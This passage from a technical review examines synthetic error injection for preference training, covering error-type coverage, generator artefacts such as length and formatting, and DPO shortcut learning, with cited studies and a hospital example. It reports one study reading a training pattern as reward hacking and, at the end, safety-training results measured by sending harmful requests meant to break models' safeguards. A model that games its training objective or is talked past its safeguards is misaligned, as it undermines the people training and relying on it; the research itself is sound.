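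The test does not measure how large a mismatch is. With a tenth as many errors in the same proportions, χ² would be 9.2 and the team would find no significant difference. With tens of thousands of errors, even a trivial difference would be significant. Cramér's V corrects for the number of errors. For two samples, V is the square root of χ² divided by the total number of errors, which for the hospital is √(92.4/400) = 0.48. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, call values from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and anything higher large. The hospital could report D, which is easier to interpret, alongside the test result.

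### Correcting the proportions afterwards

If the team has already generated 3,000 pairs in these proportions, it can multiply each pair's loss by the weight in the last column of the table. An omission pair counts eight times and a wrong-number pair 0.57 times. D falls from 0.43 to 0.03, and the weighted proportions match the real ones except for the missing "other" errors, which weighting cannot add.

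The drawback is that a few pairs now dominate. The usual estimate of how much data remains is the effective size:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of a pair, and the sums run over all pairs. If all the weights are equal, the effective size is the number of pairs. For the hospital, it is 2,910² / 10,909, or about 776, which is 26% of the 3,000. The 150 omission pairs carry 41% of the total weight, so if ten of them are faulty, they do as much harm as 80 faulty pairs would without weighting. The formula comes from estimating averages and is only a rough guide to training, but it shows how much a shortage of one type can reduce the effective size.

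Discarding pairs until the proportions match would be worse, because with only 150 omissions the team could keep about 364 pairs in total. Generating 1,087 more omissions and discarding the surplus of other types would give 3,000 pairs in nearly the right proportions, at full effective size. The team could have avoided the problem by having a program choose each error type according to the catalogue before prompting the generator for it.

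However, matching the real proportions of errors exactly isn't always best. The hospital may want more wrong negations than its model produces, because a missed allergy can kill. It may also want a minimum number of examples of each rare type. There is little direct evidence on how closely the proportions in preference pairs need to match. The most relevant result so far is from AP2O-Coder, where keeping the proportions of error types up to date raised a 7B model's score by two to three points. Matching the real proportions is a sensible default, and the team should have a reason for departing from it.

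### GPT-4's bugs and students' bugs

Educators want realistic faulty programs for teaching, so several of the best comparisons between generated and real errors come from programming courses. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to put bugs into correct programs. One prompt gave no information about students' bugs, a second listed the usual types, and a third listed the types and how often each occurs.

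Their first experiment used Java and a list of 18 types from an analysis of 37 million attempts by students to compile a program. The second used C and four types of off-by-one error, in which a program reads one element too many or too few from a list. The table includes total variation distances calculated from the percentages that MacNeil and colleagues published, with refusals and unlisted bugs counted as mismatches:

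| Information in the prompt | Java bugs outside the 18 types | Distance from students, Java | Distance from students, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Types | 6.4% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Types and frequencies | 9.6% | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Listing the types brought most of the improvement in Java, and stating the frequencies helped further in both languages. The 68.8% somewhat overstates how unrealistic the unguided bugs were, because many were logic errors. Students make these too, but the original analysis left them out because they don't stop a program from compiling.

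MacNeil and colleagues report that with stated frequencies, GPT-4's Java bugs did not differ significantly from the students' (χ² = 0.18, p = 0.91). However, the distance is still 0.28, and mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the students' errors but 17.6% of GPT-4's. This mismatch seems to have gone undetected because the test compared only three broad groups: syntax, type and other semantic errors. Comparing those groups, and leaving out bugs that fit none of the 18 types, reproduces the published value of 0.18.

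In the C experiment, all three prompts produced error proportions significantly different from the students'. Reading past the end of the list accounted for 64.6% of the students' off-by-one errors but only 30% of GPT-4's, even when the prompt stated the correct figure. When the prompt listed the types without frequencies, each of the four made up 20% or 21% of the output. GPT-4 wrote five bugs per request, and a natural way to do that is to include one of each type. It also had no access to its earlier responses. MacNeil and colleagues point out that a program could draw the types at random, which would make the proportions exact as long as the model then wrote the requested bug. Newer models may follow stated frequencies better than GPT-4 did in 2024, but a random draw adds little work.

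### Errors that look human can still be too narrow

More recent models write bugs that experts find hard to tell from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote faulty solutions to 37 exercises that had over 74,000 distinct student submissions. Two of the researchers then judged 205 student submissions and 196 from Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing their source. They took 83.7% of Claude's submissions for human work. On a five-point plausibility scale, Claude's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' averaged 3.78.

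The 83.7% is hard to interpret, because Keramati and colleagues do not report how often the judges took students' work for human. If they guessed "human" nearly every time, the figure says little about Claude. The distribution of error types is more informative:

| Error type | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as off-by-one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
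| Misunderstood concept | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Endless loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Type coverage is about 95%, since only scope errors are missing, but the distance is about 0.34. Faulty conditions and boundary errors together make up 68% of Claude's errors and 37% of the students'. The students' large "other" group includes programs with several faults at once and programs built on the wrong approach. Part of this difference arises because the instructions asked the models for exactly one logical error per program. This instruction is standard in error injection because it makes clear what a pair should teach. A hospital that follows it will get no generated summaries in which a wrong diagnosis has led to a wrong treatment and follow-up date,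 although its own model may write them.

Asking clinicians whether an error "looks realistic" is not enough to establish that generated errors match real ones. Claude's errors scored higher for plausibility than real ones because each was a clean, recognisable mistake. A generator that repeated a single textbook error could also score highly.

Keramati and colleagues also counted the structural changes separating each generated program from the most similar student program. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 16 and 25 changes, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5 averaged between 81 and 101. GPT-5 was the newer and more capable model, but its errors were less like students' errors. Because the distance is measured from each generated error to the nearest real one, it would not penalise a generator for missing most of the real errors. Measuring from each real error to the nearest generated one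 would reveal those omissions. On exercises that students found harder, the generated errors became more varied and less like the students' own.

### What happens to errors missing from the training data

Grammar correction offers the clearest link between the mix of generated errors and what a model learns from them. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) reversed ordinary correction data to train models that turn correct sentences into faulty ones, then trained other models to correct the artificial errors. The hospital could take this approach by training a small model to restore its clinicians' original errors, although even the smallest of the study's three datasets, in Estonian, had 8,935 human-corrected sentences. The study tested SFT, not preference training.

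They labelled errors in 100 Estonian sentences from each of three generators and in 100 sentences by human learners. Many of the generated edits were unusable because they swapped a word for a synonym, changed the meaning, made a word unrecognisable or, in a few cases, corrected an existing mistake. These problems affected 25.6% of the edits by the prompted GPT-4 Turbo, 34.3% of those by the prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45.7% of those by the fine-tuned Llama model. Yet the Llama model's mix of error types seemed closest to that of human learners. For preference pairs, the unusable edits matter more than the realistic mix, because a synonym swap would teach the model being trained to avoid a good sentence. A team using a fine-tuned generator would need a strict filter.

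Word-order errors and missing punctuation were too rare in the generated data, and models trained on it corrected far fewer of these mistakes than a model trained on human data. They did as well or almost as well on spelling, verb-form and noun-form errors, which the generators produced often. Luhtaru and colleagues conclude that what a model learns to correct depends closely on the error types in its training data. Models trained on errors made by randomly changing letters and words showed the same pattern more strongly, correcting spelling well but little else.

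Enough real data can make up for a poor match between generated and real errors. In Ukrainian, where 43% of the human errors involved punctuation, a model trained on a million artificial errors scored only 28.4 on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. After further training on about 31,000 human-corrected sentences, it scored 74.1, compared with 72.1 for a model trained on those sentences alone. So the artificial errors were useful, but only as preparation for training on real ones. The hospital could likewise train on its 300 real pairs last, though it can't expect so few to correct such a large mismatch.

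### The same types in different contexts

Unrealistic prompts can produce the wrong mix of errors, even when a model makes those errors naturally. Rahman and colleagues gave seven models 100 Python tasks written by hand for a benchmark and 400 tasks taken from real software projects, half older and half newer. Assertion errors, which usually mean that the program ran but gave a wrong result, made up 71.8% of errors on the benchmark, 5.3% on the older real tasks and 17.6% on the newer ones. Attempts to use a feature that an object doesn't have made up 2.1%, 49.4% and 45.7%, respectively.

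Calculated from the published shares, the total variation distance between the benchmark and the real tasks is 0.85 for the older projects and 0.74 for the newer ones. The distance between the older and newer projects is only 0.14. The models were the same throughout, so nearly all of the difference comes from the tasks and the tests that checked them. A hospital that protects privacy by having a model summarise invented patient notes could have the same problem. Invented notes are probably shorter and tidier than real ones, and a model that might overlook a fact on page 40 of a real record is unlikely to overlook it in two pages of notes.

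Generated errors can match the real ones in type and proportion but still differ within a type. Suppose the hospital's second generator follows the catalogue's proportions exactly. In this invented example, 70% of omissions in the real drafts concern facts that appear only once, in the nursing notes. Only 10% of the generator's omissions concern such facts, and the rest are main diagnoses, allergies and major drugs. The distance over the six error types is now 0, but within omissions it is 0.60. The team can detect this by recording a few details of each error, such as where the fact appears in the notes, how often it appears and which ward the patient was on. With only 80 real omissions, the team can compare two or three of these details but not every combination of them.

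### Wu and colleagues: near-complete coverage, little learning

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether good coverage is enough to teach small models to notice and repair their own mistakes while solving a problem step by step. They used Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

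The procedure ran as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions and inspected the mistakes these models still made.
2. For multiplication, they wrote a program that imitates the mistakes with six kinds of error, such as a forgotten carry or a wrong digit. They chose the frequencies by trying different settings on another model, Gemma 2 2B. For Sudoku, half the injected errors were invalid moves and half were moves that could not yet be deduced.
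3. They inserted one to four errors at random places in 20% of the training solutions. After each error came the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.
4. They ran SFT on the mixture. The loss included the admission and the correction but not the error itself, so that the models would not learn to make mistakes.

Wu and colleagues measured exact-match coverage for multiplication on 100 faulty solutions from each model trained only on correct solutions. They cut each faulty solution off just before its first mistake and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors at that point. The candidates included the real mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

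By the formula for exact matches, 10,000 samples will usually include even an error with a probability of 0.1%. But the program often gave the exact mistake a much higher probability, above 15% in 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions and in 30% of Gemma 3's. Few projects will match real errors this closely.

The training nevertheless improved accuracy only a little. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and not at all for Gemma 3.

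Wu and colleagues then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next step was an admission of a mistake. Some errors came from the injection program, and the others were natural errors made by the same base model after training only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
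| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The fall from 94% to 8% is the largest, but Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication. Gemma 3's multiplication result is therefore the best evidence that coverage alone is not enough. The program covered 99% of the model's mistakes, and the model still failed to recognise four out of five. The program imitated Qwen2.5's mistakes with higher probability, and Qwen2.5's performance fell much less. This fits the idea that a closer match helps, although two models are too few to establish it.

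Recognising an error did not always lead to correcting it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the gap between injected and natural errors arose because checking a multiplication step may be about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one, but the gap persisted. Adding randomness to the models' output didn't close it, and changing the weight of the correction steps in the loss or using more elaborate rules for placing the errors brought no improvement. They also tried prompting language models to write the errors, but the results were often implausible or explicitly labelled as mistakes.

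They conclude that the models learned to correct injected errors but not their own context-dependent errors. The coverage test began at the point where the model had gone wrong, so it measured whether the program could reproduce the mistake there. In training, the errors appeared at random places, most of them probably steps that the model would have got right. A model could then learn to treat a step as an error when it differs from what the model would have written. That rule works for injected errors but not for natural ones, because a natural error is what the model would have written. The repeated wrong steps fit this explanation, but the experiments don't test it directly.

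### What carries over to preference pairs

Wu and colleagues tested supervised self-correction rather than preference training, so their result does not show that DPO on injected errors will fail. Their loss left out the erroneous step, whereas DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. In the RISE experiments, DPO on injected errors alone improved mathematical accuracy about as much as DPO on sampled mistakes.

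The problem of context still applies, because DPO depends on the ratio between new and old probabilities, not on how probable the error was to begin with. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" for a patient with confusing notes, and a 0.01% chance for a patient with clear notes. If training cuts each probability to a tenth, both log-probability ratios are log 0.1, or −2.3. With β at 0.1, both add 0.23 to the margin and lower the loss equally. But the risk of a wrong dose falls from 60% to 6% for the first patient, and only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for the second. If a generator inserts errors mainly into easy cases, the loss can therefore fall steadily with almost no improvement, unless the model generalises from the easy cases to the hard ones.

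The hospital can check for this before training. It computes the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong text and the right text at the point where each generated error begins, then does the same for the real errors in its 300 drafts. In the real drafts, the wrong text will usually have a substantial probability, since the model wrote it. If the right text is thousands of times more probable in most generated pairs, the errors are in the wrong places. The team could then direct the generator to facts where the model's probabilities for the right and wrong text are closer. For an omission, the team compares the probability of the first word of the missing passage with that of the first word after the gap.

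Testing only on generated errors can also be misleading. In Wu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5 looked almost perfect at recognising injected mistakes in Sudoku. If the hospital tested its model only on generated pairs held out from training, it could see similarly good results and learn nothing about the errors in its real drafts.

### Coverage in the theory of preference learning

Theorists of preference learning use "coverage" in another sense. For them, it describes how well the answers in a dataset represent the answers a model might give after training, whether those answers are good or bad. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it through a ratio:

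π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and μ(y | x) is the probability that the process that produced the dataset gives that answer. Coverage is good if the constant C is small, meaning that the model gives no answer much more often than that process does. Global coverage requires this for every possible model, while local coverage requires it only for models that stay close to the frozen copy.

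Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result. For reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, local coverage is enough if the reward model's scores are bounded. This is because reinforcement learning samples new answers during training and penalises the model if they drift too far, whereas DPO uses only the answers in its fixed dataset.

Their counterexample has three possible answers, A, B and C, of which the dataset contains only A and B. A simplified version with numbers shows the problem. The frozen copy gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives C. Compare two trained models:

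| Model | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First trained model | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Second trained model | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Both trained models assign A three times the probability of B, so their DPO loss is the same. But the second model gives answer C most of the time, and the data contains no evidence about whether C is good. Real language models assign some probability to every text, including C, but the required constant can be enormous.

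To reduce the problem, Song and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that uses fresh answers from the model in training. These answers need no labels, because the penalty only measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. On Pythia 2.8B, an older small model trained to summarise Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% with plain DPO to 50.5%. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a reason to collect fresh pairs as well. In a simplified setting with enough pairs per round, each update improves the coverage of the next round's samples, so DPO on fresh pairs approaches the best model much faster than training on a fixed set.

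The hospital's generated errors could therefore match its error catalogue very well and still have poor coverage in this theoretical sense. Its injected pairs contain good summaries and near-copies with one error, but not the many other summaries that its model could start writing as training proceeds. Sampling new drafts during training would fill that gap, unlike adding more error types.

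## How a model learns the generator's habits instead of the intended distinction

Even if the hospital's generated errors match its catalogue in type, proportion and context, its model may learn little about them if a simpler difference separates the chosen summaries from the rejected ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* that a single label can mix accuracy, style, depth and other differences. In generated data, many of the unintended differences are habits of the generator.

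### Kinds of artefact

Five kinds are common. The examples are invented:

| Kind | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Length | The generator leaves out a fact, so the rejected summary is always shorter |
| Formatting | Clinicians write paragraphs and the generator writes bullet points |
| Wording typical of one model | Most rejected summaries begin "This is a summary of" |
| Traces of an edit | While inserting a wrong dose, the generator also corrects the clinician's typing errors |
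| The judge's tastes | A judge ranking two drafts prefers the more confident one |

Length and formatting can mislead even when people choose the answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

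Reward models trained on such data can exaggerate these tendencies. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then compared people's choices with those of a reward model. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the model's (+0.36). Structure was the mildest problem, because people liked it too. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

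A generator's typical wording is harder to see. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models from 2024 had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. ChatGPT used words such as "certainly" and "overall" more often, while Claude more often used "according to the text". A classifier could also tell Qwen2.5 14B from Qwen2.5 72B with 85.5% accuracy, so the problem can also affect pairs made with a large and a small model from the same family.

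These habits persist despite obvious countermeasures. For four open models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, 91.4% when they had to use plain text, and 92.2% after another model had paraphrased everything. But when one model wrote all the texts and only the sampling method varied, no classifier exceeded 59.6% accuracy at telling two methods apart. Pairs in which the trained model writes both answers therefore contain far fewer clues of this kind.

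Models also pick up these habits in training. Sun and colleagues used SFT, which reproduces a writer's style by design, to train one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma. A classifier then told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In preference training, the same habits can become the reason one answer is preferred over another.

A language model asked to change one thing in a text tends to change others too, which leaves traces of the edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues accounted for this in their experiment by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and didn't use the original, so that both texts contained traces of GPT-4o's editing.

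A judge model's preferences enter the data through its labels, even if the answers are free of artefacts. In the same study, language-model judges preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed only the labels on a fixed set of answers from two Qwen models. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those from the model trained on labels based on model size.

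### How well one habit predicts the label

Single-feature accuracy is how often one feature alone identifies the chosen answer, counting ties as half. At 50%, the feature predicts the label no better than chance.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as the use of abbreviations, the accuracy follows from two simple counts. Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and b the share in which only the rejected answer has it. The remaining pairs are ties, so

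accuracy = a + ½ × (1 − a − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

Now let t be the share of pairs in which both answers have the feature. The share of chosen answers with the feature is p⁺ = a + t, and the share of rejected answers with it is p⁻ = b + t. Subtracting removes t, which leaves a − b = p⁺ − p⁻ and

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p⁺ − p⁻|

The vertical bars make the difference positive, because a feature that is more common in rejected answers predicts the label equally well in reverse.

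Curci and colleagues prove this formula for answers that two models write independently. The derivation above doesn't need independence, because t cancels whatever its size. The formula therefore also holds when the rejected answer is an edited copy of the chosen one.

Suppose 90% of the hospital's clinician-written chosen summaries contain abbreviations such as "SOB" for shortness of breath, but only 20% of the machine-written rejected ones do. The accuracy is ½ + ½ × 0.70, or 85%. The next table shows two ways this could come about:

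| How the generator makes rejected summaries | Only the chosen one has abbreviations | Only the rejected one | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes them independently | 72% | 2% | 26% | 85% |
| Edits the chosen ones, often spelling abbreviations out | 70% | 0% | 30% | 85% |

For features with many possible values, such as length, comparing averages isn't enough, and the team has to compare the two answers within each pair. Suppose summaries average about 400 words, and rejected ones average one word more than chosen ones. If the generator writes the two summaries independently and lengths vary by about 100 words, the chosen summary is shorter in barely more than 50% of pairs. If the generator makes each rejected summary by copying the chosen one and adding exactly one word, the chosen summary is shorter in every pair, even though the averages are the same.

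### Why the easier clue wins

A model with no medical knowledge can lower the DPO loss substantially by using a feature that is 85% accurate. If it scores the independently written summaries only by whether they contain abbreviations, the loss is lowest when abbreviations add log(0.72/0.02), or about 3.6, to the margin. The average loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

The shortcut also reduces how much the model learns from the doses. Once abbreviations contribute 3.6 to the margin, the weight DPO gives to each pair that the shortcut ranks correctly drops from 0.50 to about 0.03. These pairs make up 72% of the data, and they now have almost no influence on training, even if the model hasn't learned to check doses.

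The model is likely to learn the abbreviations as a shortcut before it learns to recognise wrong doses. The abbreviations are much the same from one pair to the next, so the updates they cause reinforce each other. A wrong dose is a different number in every pair, and recognising it requires comparing the summary with the notes.

A feature that doesn't distinguish chosen from rejected responses across a whole dataset can also do so within each part of it. Suppose half of the hospital's pairs come from surgery, where 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected summaries use bullet points, and half come from general medicine, where the figures are reversed. Overall, 55% of both chosen and rejected summaries use bullet points, so this feature predicts which summary was chosen with only 50% accuracy. Within each ward the accuracy is 75%, and the model can infer the ward from the patient's notes. Curci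 and colleagues make this point about subjects such as mathematics and programming, where formatting conventions differ.

### Three headers preferred to two

Geng and colleagues used bold section headers to test how far a small, consistent difference can move a model. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer prompts that ended with a request for an exact number of bold sections, and a program checked the count. They then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples and counted the headers in its answers to new prompts, which asked for bold sections without giving a number.

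| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The chosen answers had at most three headers each, fewer than the model normally wrote. SFT moved the model towards three headers, but DPO moved it to 81. In one published example, almost every word in parts of the answer had become its own header.

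The model overshoots because the loss keeps falling as it favours headers more strongly. If each header adds w to an answer's score, and the preferred answer has three headers and the rejected one two, the margin in every pair is w × (3 − 2) = w, and the loss −log σ(w) falls as w grows. The pairs show that three headers are better than two, but not that three are enough. Only the tie to the frozen copy and the length of training limit the effect.

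This was close to a worst case. One model wrote both answers, so the number of headers was almost the only systematic difference between them, and the prompts asked for headers. Geng and colleagues also chose the training settings that worked best on a validation set, presumably those that produced the most headers. In ordinary data, a generator's habit is only one of the differences a model can learn from. Still, if every omission makes the hospital's rejected summaries four words shorter, the model could end up writing summaries far longer than any clinician's.

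### Curci and colleagues: pairs from two fixed models

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues challenged the delta learning hypothesis. They reported that pairs from one larger and one smaller model contain strong artefacts and usually train worse models than judge-ranked answers from many models.

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, those two models determine how often a habit appears in each group (p⁺ and p⁻). Generating more pairs gives a more precise estimate of the gap between these rates but doesn't reduce it. If many models write the answers, and each habit is as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones, the gap is zero on average.

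To test this, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, in which a judge had ranked answers from several models. They kept the prompts, had two models of different sizes write new answers, and marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, using a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the answer's length to reduce the bias towards long texts. They selected the training settings using separate tests.

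The first pair of generators was Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. The team trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged each model's results over seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The original data raised all six averages, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The two-model data lowered three of the averages, by up to 3.0 points, and raised the other three by less than the original data did.

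Four more pairs of writers gave similar results. The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer, by how many characters in the median pair, and the average change in test scores over four trained models, calculated from the published results:

| Who wrote the answers | Chosen answer longer | Median difference | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (many models and a judge) | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
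| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

In the Qwen and Gemma datasets, the longer answer is the preferred one more than 80% of the time. The two OLMo datasets have no such length clue, and one of them did best among the two-model datasets. But the Gemma data has the largest length gap and did as well as the other OLMo dataset, so length can't be the whole explanation.

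Curci and colleagues tested whether formatting alone could separate chosen from rejected answers to school-level mathematics problems. They trained a simple classifier on eleven features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a row of hash signs before the result, and left out length. They report an AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, of 83% for an OLMo pair with almost no difference in length and 100% for a second pair of models. At 100%, formatting separates chosen from rejected answers perfectly, so a model could learn the preference without using the mathematical content.

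The training records support the same conclusion. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher log-probability ratio, measures how well the model has learned to order the pairs. It was about 27% higher on the two-model data than on the original data, but the test scores were worse. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model improves on the training objective without getting better at the task. Reward hacking may not explain the whole gap. A 32B model's answer may be much better than a 0.6B model's, which makes the pair easier to order by quality, and a judge's inconsistent labels make the original data harder to learn.

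A mismatch between the prompts and the trained models doesn't explain the poor results. The team also trained the OLMo 2 1B model that the original dataset was made for. Its mean score on four tests rose by 4.8 points with the original data and fell by an average of 0.1 with the two-model data.

Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and train again, which they considered impractical for a large and varied dataset. Instead, they tested their explanation indirectly by adding generators.

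### Partial repair with nine generators

Across model families, size no longer reliably predicts quality, so Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their test scores. For each prompt, a program picked two tiers at random, then one model from each, and marked the higher tier's answer as chosen without a judge looking at either answer.

| Trained model | Original data | Average of five two-model datasets | Nine generators |
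|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Three of the four models gained more from nine generators than from two, though less than from the original data. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit. Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.1 points on IFEval and lost 3.1 on school-level mathematics. On the other six tests together, two models did better with nine generators than with two, and the other two models did worse.

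The design could remove only part of the problem, because only the middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. Gemma 2 27B, in the top tier, wrote about 28% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. A habit found in all of Gemma's answers and no other model's would predict which answer was chosen with 64% accuracy, compared with 100% if Gemma had written every chosen answer. A similar habit in a middle-tier model would give 50% accuracy, because that model wrote one-ninth of the chosen answers and one-ninth of the rejected ones.

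Some artefacts would remain even if the generators were perfectly mixed across preferred and rejected answers. If better models generally write longer answers, length predicts the label in any dataset that prefers better models' answers. An earlier attempt with seven generators, each used only for preferred or only for rejected answers, improved results less on average than the attempt with nine.

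### Why two studies of the same method disagree

Geng and colleagues found that pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B worked as well as the expensive Tülu 3 data. Their results are most comparable with those of Curci and colleagues for OLMo 2 models that had been through SFT but not preference training. The Qwen pairs raised the 7B version's average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with its original preference data. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, the 1B version changed by −0.9 to +0.7 points, depending on which two models wrote the responses.

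Lee and colleagues provide some support for Geng's position. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics solutions by s1-7B (chosen) and s1-3B (rejected), so authorship predicted the label. The result was about as good as training on right and wrong solutions that all came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, where authorship couldn't predict the label.

Several differences may explain the conflict:

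- **Length.** Geng's chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones on average, at 709 tokens against 777. The smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which is a fault worth learning to avoid. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and in their Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen answers were usually much longer.
- **Tuning.** Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates, dataset sizes and values of β, then ran the best setting with five random seeds and kept the best run. Curci and colleagues found two-model data unusually sensitive to the learning rate, with high rates sometimes leaving a model worse than before DPO. They extended their search to lower rates only after the first experiments, so the six-model comparison may understate what such data can do.
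- **The trained model.** Geng's main results come from 7B and 8B models and writers of about the same ability or weaker. Most of Curci's trained models were smaller, and several of the writers were far stronger. Geng and colleagues had themselves found that pairing a 72B model with a 32B or 14B one made an 8B model worse.

A language-model judge's bias toward certain styles might also have inflated Geng's scores. One of the 11 tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses such a judge, and the trained model's score on it rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that test, the average gain is still 4.3 points, and the two datasets remain level.

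No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would keep Geng's 8B model and prompts and change only the number of writers. The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Most of Curci's two-model datasets produced small gains on average, and with Mistral 7B the Gemma pair (+0.8) beat the original data (+0.5). A large real difference in quality can apparently outweigh the artefacts, but developers can't rely on this.

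### When adding models made safety worse

If more generators weaken artefacts, it seems odd that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that answers from other models harmed safety training. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and built several preference datasets from the same 10,000 prompts about harmful topics. After DPO, they sent each model 100 harmful requests designed to test its safeguards. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is better:

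| Trained model | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | A larger model's answer over the model's own | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 47 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 50 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 66 | 69 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 68 | 39 | 29 |

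In the last two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. With only 100 requests, gaps of a few points, such as Qwen2's 30 and 27, could be chance, but the gap between the first and last columns is too large to be chance.

In the first two datasets, the outside model wrote every chosen answer and the trained model wrote every rejected one, so any difference between the models' habits was a clue to which answer was chosen. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, a simple linear classifier separated them from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to rely on a superficial clue. When the trained model wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly.

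Drawing both answers from 11 models worked much better, as expected from the argument about mixing. It was still worse than using only the model's own answers, perhaps because the reward model tended to choose answers by some models and reject answers by others.

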